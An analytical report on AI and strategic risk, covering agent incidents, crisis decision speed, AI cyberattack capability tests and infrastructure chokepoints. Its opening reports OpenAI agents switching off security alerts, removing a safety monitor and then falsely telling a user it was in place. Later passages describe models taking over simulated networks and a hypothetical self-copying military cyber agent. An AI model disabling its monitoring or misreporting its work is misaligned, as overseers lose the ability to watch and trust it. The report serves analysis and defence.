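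In two further cases that October, agents weakened systems meant to shorten N. On 3 October an agent repairing a testing system switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat, and it treated that instruction as a reason to suppress the alerts. On 6 October OpenAI discovered that another agent, while moving a program, had removed its safety monitor to match a reference version. The agent then falsely told the user that it had left the monitor in place. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

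OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. It began work on making monitors harder to disable and on testing whether models tend to evade them. It did not rank the two cases among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). However, the Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

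The first of the two October cases fits Perrow's theory well, because an instruction about chat messages and a system for sending alerts were each sensible but combined in a way nobody had planned. The Medicare breach fits less well, because a single component, the agent, did something it should not have done.

Together, the incidents support Jackson's expectation of frequent small accidents, but they all come from a single company that chose to look for them and publish them. Their number is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave elsewhere, and a company that reports no incidents may not have looked for any.

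### Shorter decision times between states

Governments in a crisis face a harder version of the same problem, because each must also guess how quickly the other can act. Suppose two rival states both use AI to find targets and plan strikes. One sees the other's aircraft moving. It knows that its rival's tools have cut the time between a decision and an attack, so it believes it has less time to check what the movement means. It puts its missile crews on alert as a precaution. The rival detects the alert within minutes, and its analysts, who are just as short of time, read it as preparation for an attack.

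Each government responds sensibly to what it sees, as most of the trading programs did in the 2010 flash crash. But an exchange could halt trading for five seconds, and no equivalent body can make two states pause. They have to rely on hotlines and their leaders' willingness to wait, which help only if people have time to act. The danger grows if either government lets machines fire weapons without human approval, whether from ships, from the ground or, in some plans, from orbit.

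No war has started this way, so the case rests on reasoning and analogy. But tools that could shorten decisions already exist. The best known, the Maven Smart System from the US company Palantir, combines information from satellites, drones and other sensors and picks out possible targets for officers to consider. NATO announced in August 2026 that its version had reached full operational capability. Some 550 people had used it in exercises at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

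US forces use the Maven system in the Persian Gulf. Ved Shinde writes in the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* that it speeds up targeting decisions tenfold without any loss of analytical judgement. The claim about judgement needs much stronger evidence than the claim about speed. An officer with an hour to review six proposed targets can spend ten minutes on each, but only one minute on each if the software proposes sixty. The officer still approves every target, but that approval is a much weaker check unless the headquarters adds reviewers as fast as the software adds proposals.

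In the Military Strategy Magazine article, the strategist M.L.R. Smith separates intelligence, the ability to gather information and reason from it, from judgement. Smith argues that judgement becomes more important as machines make analysis abundant, and leaves open whether machines might eventually exercise it too. In a crisis, software may show a leader within seconds that a rival has moved its missiles, but the reason for the move remains as uncertain as before.

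Automation might also deter an adversary. Shinde recounts a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the US Navy blockaded Cuba to keep out Soviet weapons. In it, the American ships carry autonomous weapons programmed to fire at any vessel that crosses the blockade line. A Soviet captain who believed this would know that crossing meant war, and might turn back. But Moscow would have to believe it, and governments have an obvious reason to bluff about what their machines will do. A malfunction could also start the war the weapons were meant to prevent. In the real crisis, both governments could change their minds while the ships were still at sea.

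### AI models in crisis games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models behave when they run governments, using eight imaginary nations. On each simulated day, each nation chose from a list of actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated to some extent, often in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up their arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

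*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed on how to respond but differed significantly in particular actions.

These results are a good reason not to let a language model manage a crisis. But they are weak evidence about what newer models would do, because models have changed a great deal since 2024 and small changes in the instructions can change how a model plays. A game also has no real consequences for the model. Governments are much more likely to use a model as an adviser than to put it in charge, and a frightened or sceptical leader may ignore its suggestions.

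The games have a more basic limitation as evidence about the danger of short decision times, because a turn that stands for a whole day does not put a leader under pressure to decide in minutes. To test the effect of that pressure, researchers would need to give some human teams with AI advisers an hour to decide and others five minutes, then compare how often each group escalated.

### Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time

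Better information and faster analysis can also give leaders more time. The Cuban missile crisis is again the best example. An American spy plane photographed the Soviet missile sites on 14 October 1962, and President Kennedy saw the evidence two days later. He did not announce the discovery until 22 October. Early warning gave him and his advisers almost a week to argue in private, and they moved away from an immediate air strike towards a blockade.

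AI could also give people more time to decide when something physical sets the deadline. A long-range nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target. If analysts need 12 minutes to decide whether a warning is genuine, leaders have at most 18 minutes left. If software can do the same checking reliably in two minutes, they have up to 28. If the software shows that the warning is a false alarm, leaders no longer need to decide how to respond. These gains depend on the software being right, and on leaders having an independent way to check it, such as a second type of sensor.

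The argument is weaker when the deadline comes from fear of the other side. Kennedy had those days because the Soviet government did not know what he had seen. With equally fast tools, Soviet analysts might have spotted the American preparations by the second or third day, and the advisers who wanted an air strike would have had a strong case for launching it at once.

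## Cyberspace: attack and defence when skilled work becomes cheap

Breaking into a well-run company's computer network is skilled work that few people can do well. Intruders have to find a weakness, work out how the network fits together and move from machine to machine, which can take a team days or weeks. AI could end the shortage of people with these skills, as it could end a shortage of programmers or accountants.

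The argument that an automated economy would therefore be more exposed to attack has three premises:

1. A shortage of skilled people has limited the number of serious attacks.
2. AI removes the shortage, because an attacker with one capable AI agent can run many more.
3. The same transition puts more of the economy within reach of software, because AI agents release cargo, pay invoices and control machines that used to need a person.

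These premises imply more attacks, with more to lose from each. But defenders can use the same AI, so more attacks would succeed only if AI helped attackers more than defenders. That condition is the hardest part of the argument to establish.

### What limited attacks before AI

For a criminal who wants money, a target is worth attacking when

p × V > C,

where p is the chance of success, V is what the attacker would gain and C is the cost of trying. Suppose an attempt costs $20,000 in skilled labour and works one time in four. Only targets worth more than $80,000 are then worth the trouble. If AI cuts the cost to $200, the threshold falls to $800, and a village dentist becomes a sensible target.

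Evidence about attackers partly supports the idea that a shortage of skill has limited attacks. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Georgetown University researcher Lohn (2025) writes that some governments have large teams and their own covert networks, while terrorists and political activists have mostly lacked the ability to mount sophisticated attacks. But nobody has a reliable figure for C. Lohn notes that estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by a factor of a million.

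Attackers also face obstacles other than a lack of skill. A thief who has copied a firm's files still has to collect a ransom without getting caught, and a government that could black out a rival's cities needs a reason to risk retaliation. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but probably not to change their basic goals.

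Cheap skilled work should therefore matter most to criminals and small groups that could not hire experts. Large intelligence services already employ experts, so they would mainly gain the ability to work on many more targets at once.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks by running them on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

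The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. A later version solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. It expected the range to stay difficult for some time. Two OpenAI models solved it without human help the first time AISI used it (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

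| | The Last Ones (April) | Zero Energy (December) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak route planted for the model to find | Yes | No |
| Security staff fighting back | None | None |
| Starting point | Access to the network | More internal access than AISI intended |
| Completed runs solved | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The best run cost about $50. These costs are well below the $2,000 that an expert charging $100 an hour would cost for the 20 hours of work in the much easier April test.

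AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with the models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get round its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining failures are still a problem because an attacker can ask again after a refusal. However, OpenAI also monitors accounts and sets stricter limits for those it considers risky.

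Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models a head start. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The test is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. The test network had automated defences but no security staff, and it was smaller than most company networks. All the runs took place on this network, so twelve successes in a row cannot show how the model would do against a differently built one. Even on this network, they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence.

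AISI nevertheless called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and the result agrees with tests elsewhere. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for leading developers, used challenges involving real software and hardware. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "elite" challenges, the top category. GPT-6 Astra's higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the difficulty labels are rough.

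Progress has been faster than AISI forecast. One AISI measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI also thinks much of the models' skill at cyber attacks comes from general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a developer cannot easily build a model that is excellent at writing software but poor at attacking it.

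If open-weight models reach similar skill, attackers will no longer need OpenAI's permission, because anyone can download these models, run them and remove their safeguards. In 2025 open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on AISI's cyber tests, and the gap later narrowed. With a lag of 6 to 10 months, they would match the December result between June and October 2027. AISI warns that the earlier gap does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

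### Agents with too much access

How much of the economy attackers can reach depends on how many AI agents companies use and how much access those agents have. An intruder gains little by taking over an agent that can only read a product catalogue, but far more by taking over one that can pay suppliers.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% applied access controls consistently. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts to rank what would most improve AI security, and better permission systems for agents came third. Some of the researchers disclose a conflict of interest because they work for companies that sell AI security services, but the Cloud Security Alliance findings also suggest a need for better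 permission systems.

Choi, an economist of information systems at the University at Albany, asks how a company should respond. In Choi's model, a company chooses how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on security (d). Its profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d.

θ is the AI's capability, and μ measures how well the company has organised itself to use it. α²/2 is the cost of reorganising work. The chance of a breach is α/(α + d), which rises with deployment, α, and falls with security spending, d. A breach costs λαθ, where λ is high if the company is bad at containing damage. The loss grows with θ because Choi assumes that companies give more capable AI wider access.

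When λθ is greater than 1, the company does best by spending d = α(√(λθ) − 1) on security. The best level of deployment is then

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ),

provided the result is positive. Better AI reduces deployment whenever θ is smaller than λ. With λ = 4 and μ = 5, in arbitrary units:

| AI capability (θ) | Best deployment without cyber risk | Best deployment with cyber risk | Chance of a breach |
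|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | 14 | 3 | 17% |
| 16 | 21 | 6 | 13% |

When capability rises from 1 to 4, the company cuts its deployment from 3 to 2 because the extra security cost outweighs the extra output. Breaches become less likely only because the company spends more to prevent them, and each one would do more damage. Above a capability of 4, the productivity gain is large enough for deployment to grow again.

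The result depends on the assumed link between capability and access. Choi presents this link as a condition that holds in some companies, and accepts that the surveys are consistent with it but do not prove it. If a company gives each agent only the access its task requires, the effect weakens or disappears. The model also does not let the company choose how capable its AI is. In the example, profit falls from 4.5 to 2 as capability rises from 1 to 4, so a real company would do better to keep its older AI if it could.

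In the model, a company that counts only its own losses will deploy too much AI if a breach also harms its customers and suppliers. Competition adds to the pressure to deploy AI, as it added to the pressure on the ports that let their trained crews go.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

The offence-defence balance is the relative advantage a technology gives attackers and defenders. The political scientist Robert Jervis proposed the idea in 1978 to help assess the likelihood of war, since states have less reason to attack when defence is easier. On land, a common rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times as many troops as the defender. Many specialists believe attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, though specialists have argued about this for decades.

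Lohn collected nine arguments for each side from earlier research, along with 48 claims about the nature of cyber conflict, and considered how AI might change each. Lohn concluded that no single answer was possible. AI can lower the cost of an attack while limiting the damage, and it can help a bank with a large security team more than a school with none.

Cheap AI labour may favour attackers because it makes many attempts affordable, and they need only one success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one break-in. Attempts are rarely independent, though, and repeating a failed attack on the same company will usually fail again. The calculation works better for an attacker who tries 100 different companies and does not care which one they break into.

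After a break-in, the odds can favour the defender, who may need to spot the intruder only once. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, as in AISI's April test, and each step has a 95% chance of escaping notice. The chance of completing all 32 unnoticed is 0.95³², or about 19%. If better monitoring cuts the chance at each step to 90%, the chance of completing the whole attack unnoticed falls to about 3%. AISI's tests could not measure this advantage because nobody was watching the networks. The advantage is also small for a company with no one to read the alerts, as when emails went unread at Knight Capital.

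Defenders also own their systems, so they can arrange them as they choose, inspect them from inside and repair flaws before anyone attacks. AISI tried this on a test version of its own cloud platform. Its staff spent two weeks looking for errors with the help of several leading models, and they found and fixed several errors, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. An outsider would have had to find that error without the staff's access and knowledge.

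But defenders have to be more careful with AI than attackers do. An attacker whose agent crashes a hospital's computers by mistake loses a target, but the same mistake by the hospital's own agent could harm patients. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September 2026 that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. He expected AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defence caught up.

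Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the company's security team wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The team first tried commercial models, but these blocked the work because analysing an attack requires showing the model hostile code. The team then used a Chinese open-weight model and finished in hours rather than days. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, calls this an "access asymmetry", since attackers can use any tool they can steal or download. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of a company that sells AI software to armed forces and admits a commercial interest in looser access. OpenAI now offers approved security users a more permissive version of its model. This should help defenders, but a criminal with a stolen account could also use it.

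On present evidence, AI probably favours attackers for now, especially against small organisations. But a large company that uses AI to inspect its own software and has staff on duty overnight may end up safer than before.

### The race between finding and fixing flaws

A software flaw can stay hidden for years. Once somebody finds it, the developer has to write and publish an update that removes it, called a patch. Publishing the patch also reveals the flaw to attackers, so every user has to install it before attackers exploit the flaw.

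If a company takes 30 days to test and install a patch, and attackers take 20 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, the company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the company still takes 30, it is exposed for 29 days. AI may have helped the developer write the patch much sooner, but that does not help a company slow to install it.

By the autumn of 2026, developers were releasing large numbers of patches. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also quotes Horne on technology companies fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Record reported that the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse had already told organisations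 to prepare for a "patch wave".

Fixing a software flaw protects only the people who install the fix. If 50 patches arrive each week and an IT department can test and install only 20, it will be 300 behind after ten weeks. It can work faster by skipping some tests, but then a bad update could stop the business. New flaws may also keep appearing. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI-written code can spread vulnerable software more quickly.

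The year's best-known race to patch software involved PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would strike before websites could update. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily restricted access to their sites, TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

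By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. But nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

Defenders thus seem to have held off attackers for the first five days, partly by restricting their own sites, which was itself disruptive. Five days is too short to rule out quieter break-ins, since OpenAI took up to 54 days to record its own agent's breach of the Medicare portal. Still, the case shows that a widespread flaw need not lead to immediate disaster, even when AI helps to find it and the news gets out early.

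### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

Evidence of more attacks took longer to appear than evidence of more flaws. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but analysts had not seen a comparable rise in attacks, and experts still had not seen one in early November. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The rise may have gone unnoticed earlier because victims take time to discover and report break-ins.

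Japan has some of the clearest figures. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 7 a day in the spring. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count does not show how many. Reports can also rise because one breached supplier affects many customers, so the figures are better evidence that breaches surged than of why they did.

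The FBI warned on 5 December that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October. The targets included government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure worldwide, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). CISA, the US cyber security agency, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI named no victims and gave no number of incidents, and people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

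The warning centred on ARTEX, a free tool that security professionals can use to test their own networks. It appeared in July, and attackers were misusing it within weeks. The code-sharing site GitHub removed it on 8 October. A later search found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. About 90% of them had first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the figure is not a count of attackers, but it shows that a takedown achieves little once people have copied the software.

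*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI wants organisations to contain attacks automatically but keep human approval for payments. Software that disconnects a suspicious laptop by mistake interrupts an employee's work for an afternoon, but a $2 million payment to a thief may be impossible to reverse.

The NCSC was more reassuring about the attacks themselves. It found that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that their tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already get. The tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly, but they made so much noise that they were easy to detect. The agency concluded that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

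Such practice includes installing updates, limiting who can access what, and keeping records that staff check. These basics don't protect organisations that neglect them, and attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten password that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC also sees only the attacks that somebody detects, so careful intruders are probably missing from its sample.

This reassurance is compatible with AISI's December result, in which models broke into a network that followed many standard defensive practices, because the two findings concern different attackers. The attackers the NCSC described often used cheap open-weight models or access bought from illicit resellers, whereas AISI tested one of the strongest models available, with its safeguards off, on a network with no one to respond to the attack. Good practice may well be enough against the tools now in common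 use but fall short once criminals have something like GPT-6.2 Astra. Organisations therefore have until that skill spreads to improve their defences.

### Military agents that could spread by themselves

The argument that a catastrophe is possible depends on weapons that need no human supervision. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) define MAICAs as fully autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyber operations. They found no public evidence that anyone had deployed one.

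Dubber and Lazar, researchers at the Australian National University, argue in three steps that such agents could cause a catastrophe.

AI that can run an entire cyberattack by itself is close. Cyberattacks go through a series of stages, from studying the target to achieving the attacker's goal, and AI tools could already handle nearly all of them in 2025. They were weakest at deciding independently what to do once inside the target. Dubber and Lazar thought a reliable system for directing the whole operation was plausible but did not yet exist. AISI's later results show much stronger performance at this step, with models going from a general goal to control of a network without help.

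Governments have reasons to build such agents. A state can coerce a rival by threatening to cut off its electricity, fuel or water, so a military agent would probably be designed to attack those services. An agent could also serve as a "dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts it off from its networks. That might appeal to smaller countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar fear that these incentives would push states to deploy agents before testing them fully.

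Finally, such an agent could be very hard to stop if its owner lost control of it. A malfunctioning armed drone runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software can copy itself to new machines, so some copies may keep running after others are removed.

The last step has a weakness because a leading AI model needs specialised chips that ordinary office computers lack, so it could not copy itself onto every machine it breaks into. It could control those machines from a data centre, but the data centre's owner could then shut it down. A small model that runs on ordinary hardware would be harder to stop but probably less capable. The danger is much greater if small models become capable enough, or if an agent takes over several data centres in different countries.

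Causing a blackout also takes more than breaking into a power company's office network, because equipment varies from plant to plant and operators can often switch to manual control. The later Mythos version's success on Cooling Tower shows that industrial systems are not out of reach, but that was a simulation too. Cyberattacks have also done less in war than many people feared. Lohn notes that many scholars consider their effects small and reversible so far, and that they played a limited role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. However, this record comes mostly from attacks directed by people, so it is weaker evidence about agents that can work on thousands of targets at once.

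A global catastrophe therefore seems possible, but only if a state builds an agent to attack infrastructure, loses control of it, and cannot find or switch off the computers it runs on. Dubber and Lazar want governments to prevent others from acquiring such weapons, develop defences against AI agents, and maintain manual or analogue backups for essential services. These measures would be useful even if the catastrophe never happens. For example, a water company that can still open its valves by hand will cope better with an ordinary criminal attack.

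### When a cyber risk becomes strategic

A cyber risk becomes strategic when it could stop a government from doing something essential or force it to change its policy. The attacker does not have to be a foreign state. Lohn's examples of targets for criminals include schools, hospitals and oil pipelines, and an attack on a pipeline may or may not be strategic.

Suppose a gang disables a fuel pipeline and demands a ransom, and the region has ten days of fuel in storage. If engineers restore the pipeline in six days, the attack is an expensive crime, but if they need fifteen, ambulances and food lorries begin to run out of fuel and the government may have to negotiate. The gang demands the same money in both cases, but the second attack is strategic because the repair takes longer than the reserves last.

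Cheap skilled labour can also turn ordinary crimes into a strategic problem if many happen at once. A national response team that can help five companies at a time might cope with fifty attacks spread over a year, but not with fifty in a week. Such a surge could happen without anyone planning it, if many gangs began using the same tool in the same month. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on UK critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*), and the number that arrive together may matter as much as their sophistication.

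An intruder who copies the design of a weapon, the control codes of a satellite or the trained weights of a leading AI model can cause strategic harm while every service keeps running normally. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted gave their highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets.

The same tools make it harder to tell crime from a hostile act by a state. Both criminals and state-sponsored groups have used ARTEX, according to the FBI, and some governments protect or direct criminals on their territory. A government that loses part of its power grid to an attack may not know for weeks whether the attackers were criminals or working for a state. In a military crisis, officials might have only hours to decide how to respond, and could retaliate against a state that was not involved.

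## The Earth's surface: data centres, chips, power and cables as targets

An attacker can stop a computer network by destroying the building that houses it. An economy run by AI agents depends on chip factories, data centres, power equipment and undersea cables, even though its workers are software and much of what they produce is data. Some of this infrastructure would take years to replace.

### A test for chokepoints

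A chokepoint is a place, firm or component that many depend on and that is hard to replace. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, give the example of nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives in the First World War. Most came from Chile, and the British navy blocked the shipments. Germany still fought on for four years, largely because its chemical industry had learned to make nitrates from nitrogen in the air.

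The test therefore has to cover more than importance. It asks how much depends on the thing, how long it would take to replace, and who controls it. The first two answers give a rough measure of the damage:

loss = D × (R − B),

where D is the value of the output that stops each day, R is the number of days needed to replace what was lost, and B is the number of days users can manage without it. If B is larger than R, nothing is lost. Control determines who could cut off the supply, and how. An owner can refuse service and a government can forbid it, but an enemy usually has to use force.

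Suppose the automated port handles $2 million of business a day and can work by hand for ten days. If its data centre burns down and takes 30 days to replace, the port loses 20 days of business, or $40 million. If a tested copy of the system can take over from another country within a day, the port loses no business.

| | What depends on it | Time to replace | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's advanced chip factories | Most new AI chips | Four years or more | The manufacturer TSMC and Taiwan's government, though China could blockade the island |
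| A one-gigawatt data centre | AI services of one or a few companies | A year or more to rebuild, but hours if there is spare capacity elsewhere | Its owner and the host government |
| A grid connection for such a site | One data centre | Often several years | The local electricity company |
| A large transformer | A site or district | Often two years or more without a spare | The electricity company and a few manufacturers |
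| A group of undersea cables | A region's links to other continents | Weeks, or months in a war zone | Telecoms and technology companies, which cannot guard the whole route |

### Chips from Taiwan

Taiwan is the clearest chokepoint of the five. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those Nvidia designs for AI. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note that even the United States and China, the two leading AI producers, rely on Taiwanese factories and on foreign lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced of these machines.

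New chip factories take years to build. TSMC had ample money and was building in peacetime, but its first advanced factory in Arizona, announced in May 2020, did not begin large-scale production until late 2024. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so a long blockade could shut down the factories there by cutting off their electricity, without a direct attack on them.

If Taiwan were lost, chips already installed elsewhere would keep running, so an AI-driven economy would keep working at first. But it could no longer add compute as fast as explosive growth requires. Epoch AI found that the record for the computing capacity of a single AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a one-year halt in chip deliveries would leave the largest site with less than a third of the capacity it would otherwise have reached.

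### The largest data centres

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, an Indiana site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computers. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

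The Colossus 2 data centre cost an estimated $35.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), and three companies use it, including Anthropic. Epoch AI expects it to reach 1,531 MW in early 2027. None of the Chinese sites Epoch AI has studied is comparable. *AI data centers* (2026) puts the computing capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at about 7% of that of Colossus 2.

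The concentration is likely to continue. North America accounts for 80% of the power planned for the giant data centre projects that companies proposed in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). Most of the world's future AI capacity would therefore be far from most potential enemies' missiles, but within reach of saboteurs and subject to one government's law.

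The world does not depend on any single data centre, but a company that trains its models at one site could lose a year's lead over its rivals if that site were put out of action. This is why some strategists discuss sabotaging a rival's AI programme as a form of deterrence.

### Power and cables

A data centre is often easier to stop from outside, by damaging its power supply. Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, stand in the open, and manufacturers build large ones to order. In April 2013, gunmen shot at the Metcalf substation in California and disabled 17 transformers. The electricity company avoided a major blackout by rerouting power but needed 27 days for repairs. Rerouting would be harder for a data centre that uses more electricity than San Diego.

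Some developers avoid waiting years for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. Uptime Institute found that developers of the largest proposed campuses plan to run them without any grid connection. The owner of Colossus 2 installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi to get power quickly. A site with its own turbines can keep running during a blackout, but it depends on a gas pipeline and spare parts.

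Undersea cables carry nearly all data between continents. Ships' anchors and fishing gear damge them well over a hundred times a year, but users rarely notice because operators reroute the traffic. Damage is more dangerous where many cables run close together. Seventeen pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). In March 2026, the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz, another cable route, were both in conflict zones. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at Kentik, knew of no occasion when both had closed at once.

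War also slows repairs. Three Red Sea cables broke in early 2024, probably because a ship hit by a Houthi missile dragged its anchor across them, and repairs took months. An AI agent's written instructions need very little capacity, so one surviving cable could carry a great many of them if operators gave them priority. But a port whose agents run on another continent would stop if its last link failed, even if every computer was intact.

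### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

The United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March, "objects" struck an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. That time comes from AWS's log, quoted in Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* (2026). Some later accounts put the strike before dawn, probably because AWS gave the time as 4:30 a.m. US Pacific time.

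Firefighters shut off the building's power, including its backup generators. Backup generators can keep a data centre running through a blackout, but they can't help when a fire makes it unsafe to leave the power on.

AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three "availability zones". The zones are separate but within 100 km of one another, so that if one fails, another can take over (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). This worked at first, and AWS reported that the other UAE zones were running normally. But drones also hit a data centre in a second zone. By the next day, AWS's main storage and database services were producing many errors, according to CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*. 404 Media counted around 60 AWS services down in the region. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software had outages.

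Late on 2 March AWS confirmed that drones had struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had landed near one in Bahrain. The drones caused structural damage and damaged power supplies, and in some cases water from the firefighting caused further damage.

The disruption lasted far longer than a normal cloud outage:

- Early April: another strike hit Bahrain. It disrupted a second zone and took the whole region offline.
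- 30 April: AWS expected repairs in both countries to take several months. It still listed 37 UAE services as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*.
- 21 July: Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed the Bahrain site. AWS had moved its operations elsewhere in early April, as Morales (2026), in *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*, reports.
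- 15 September: AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in the UAE zone hit first.

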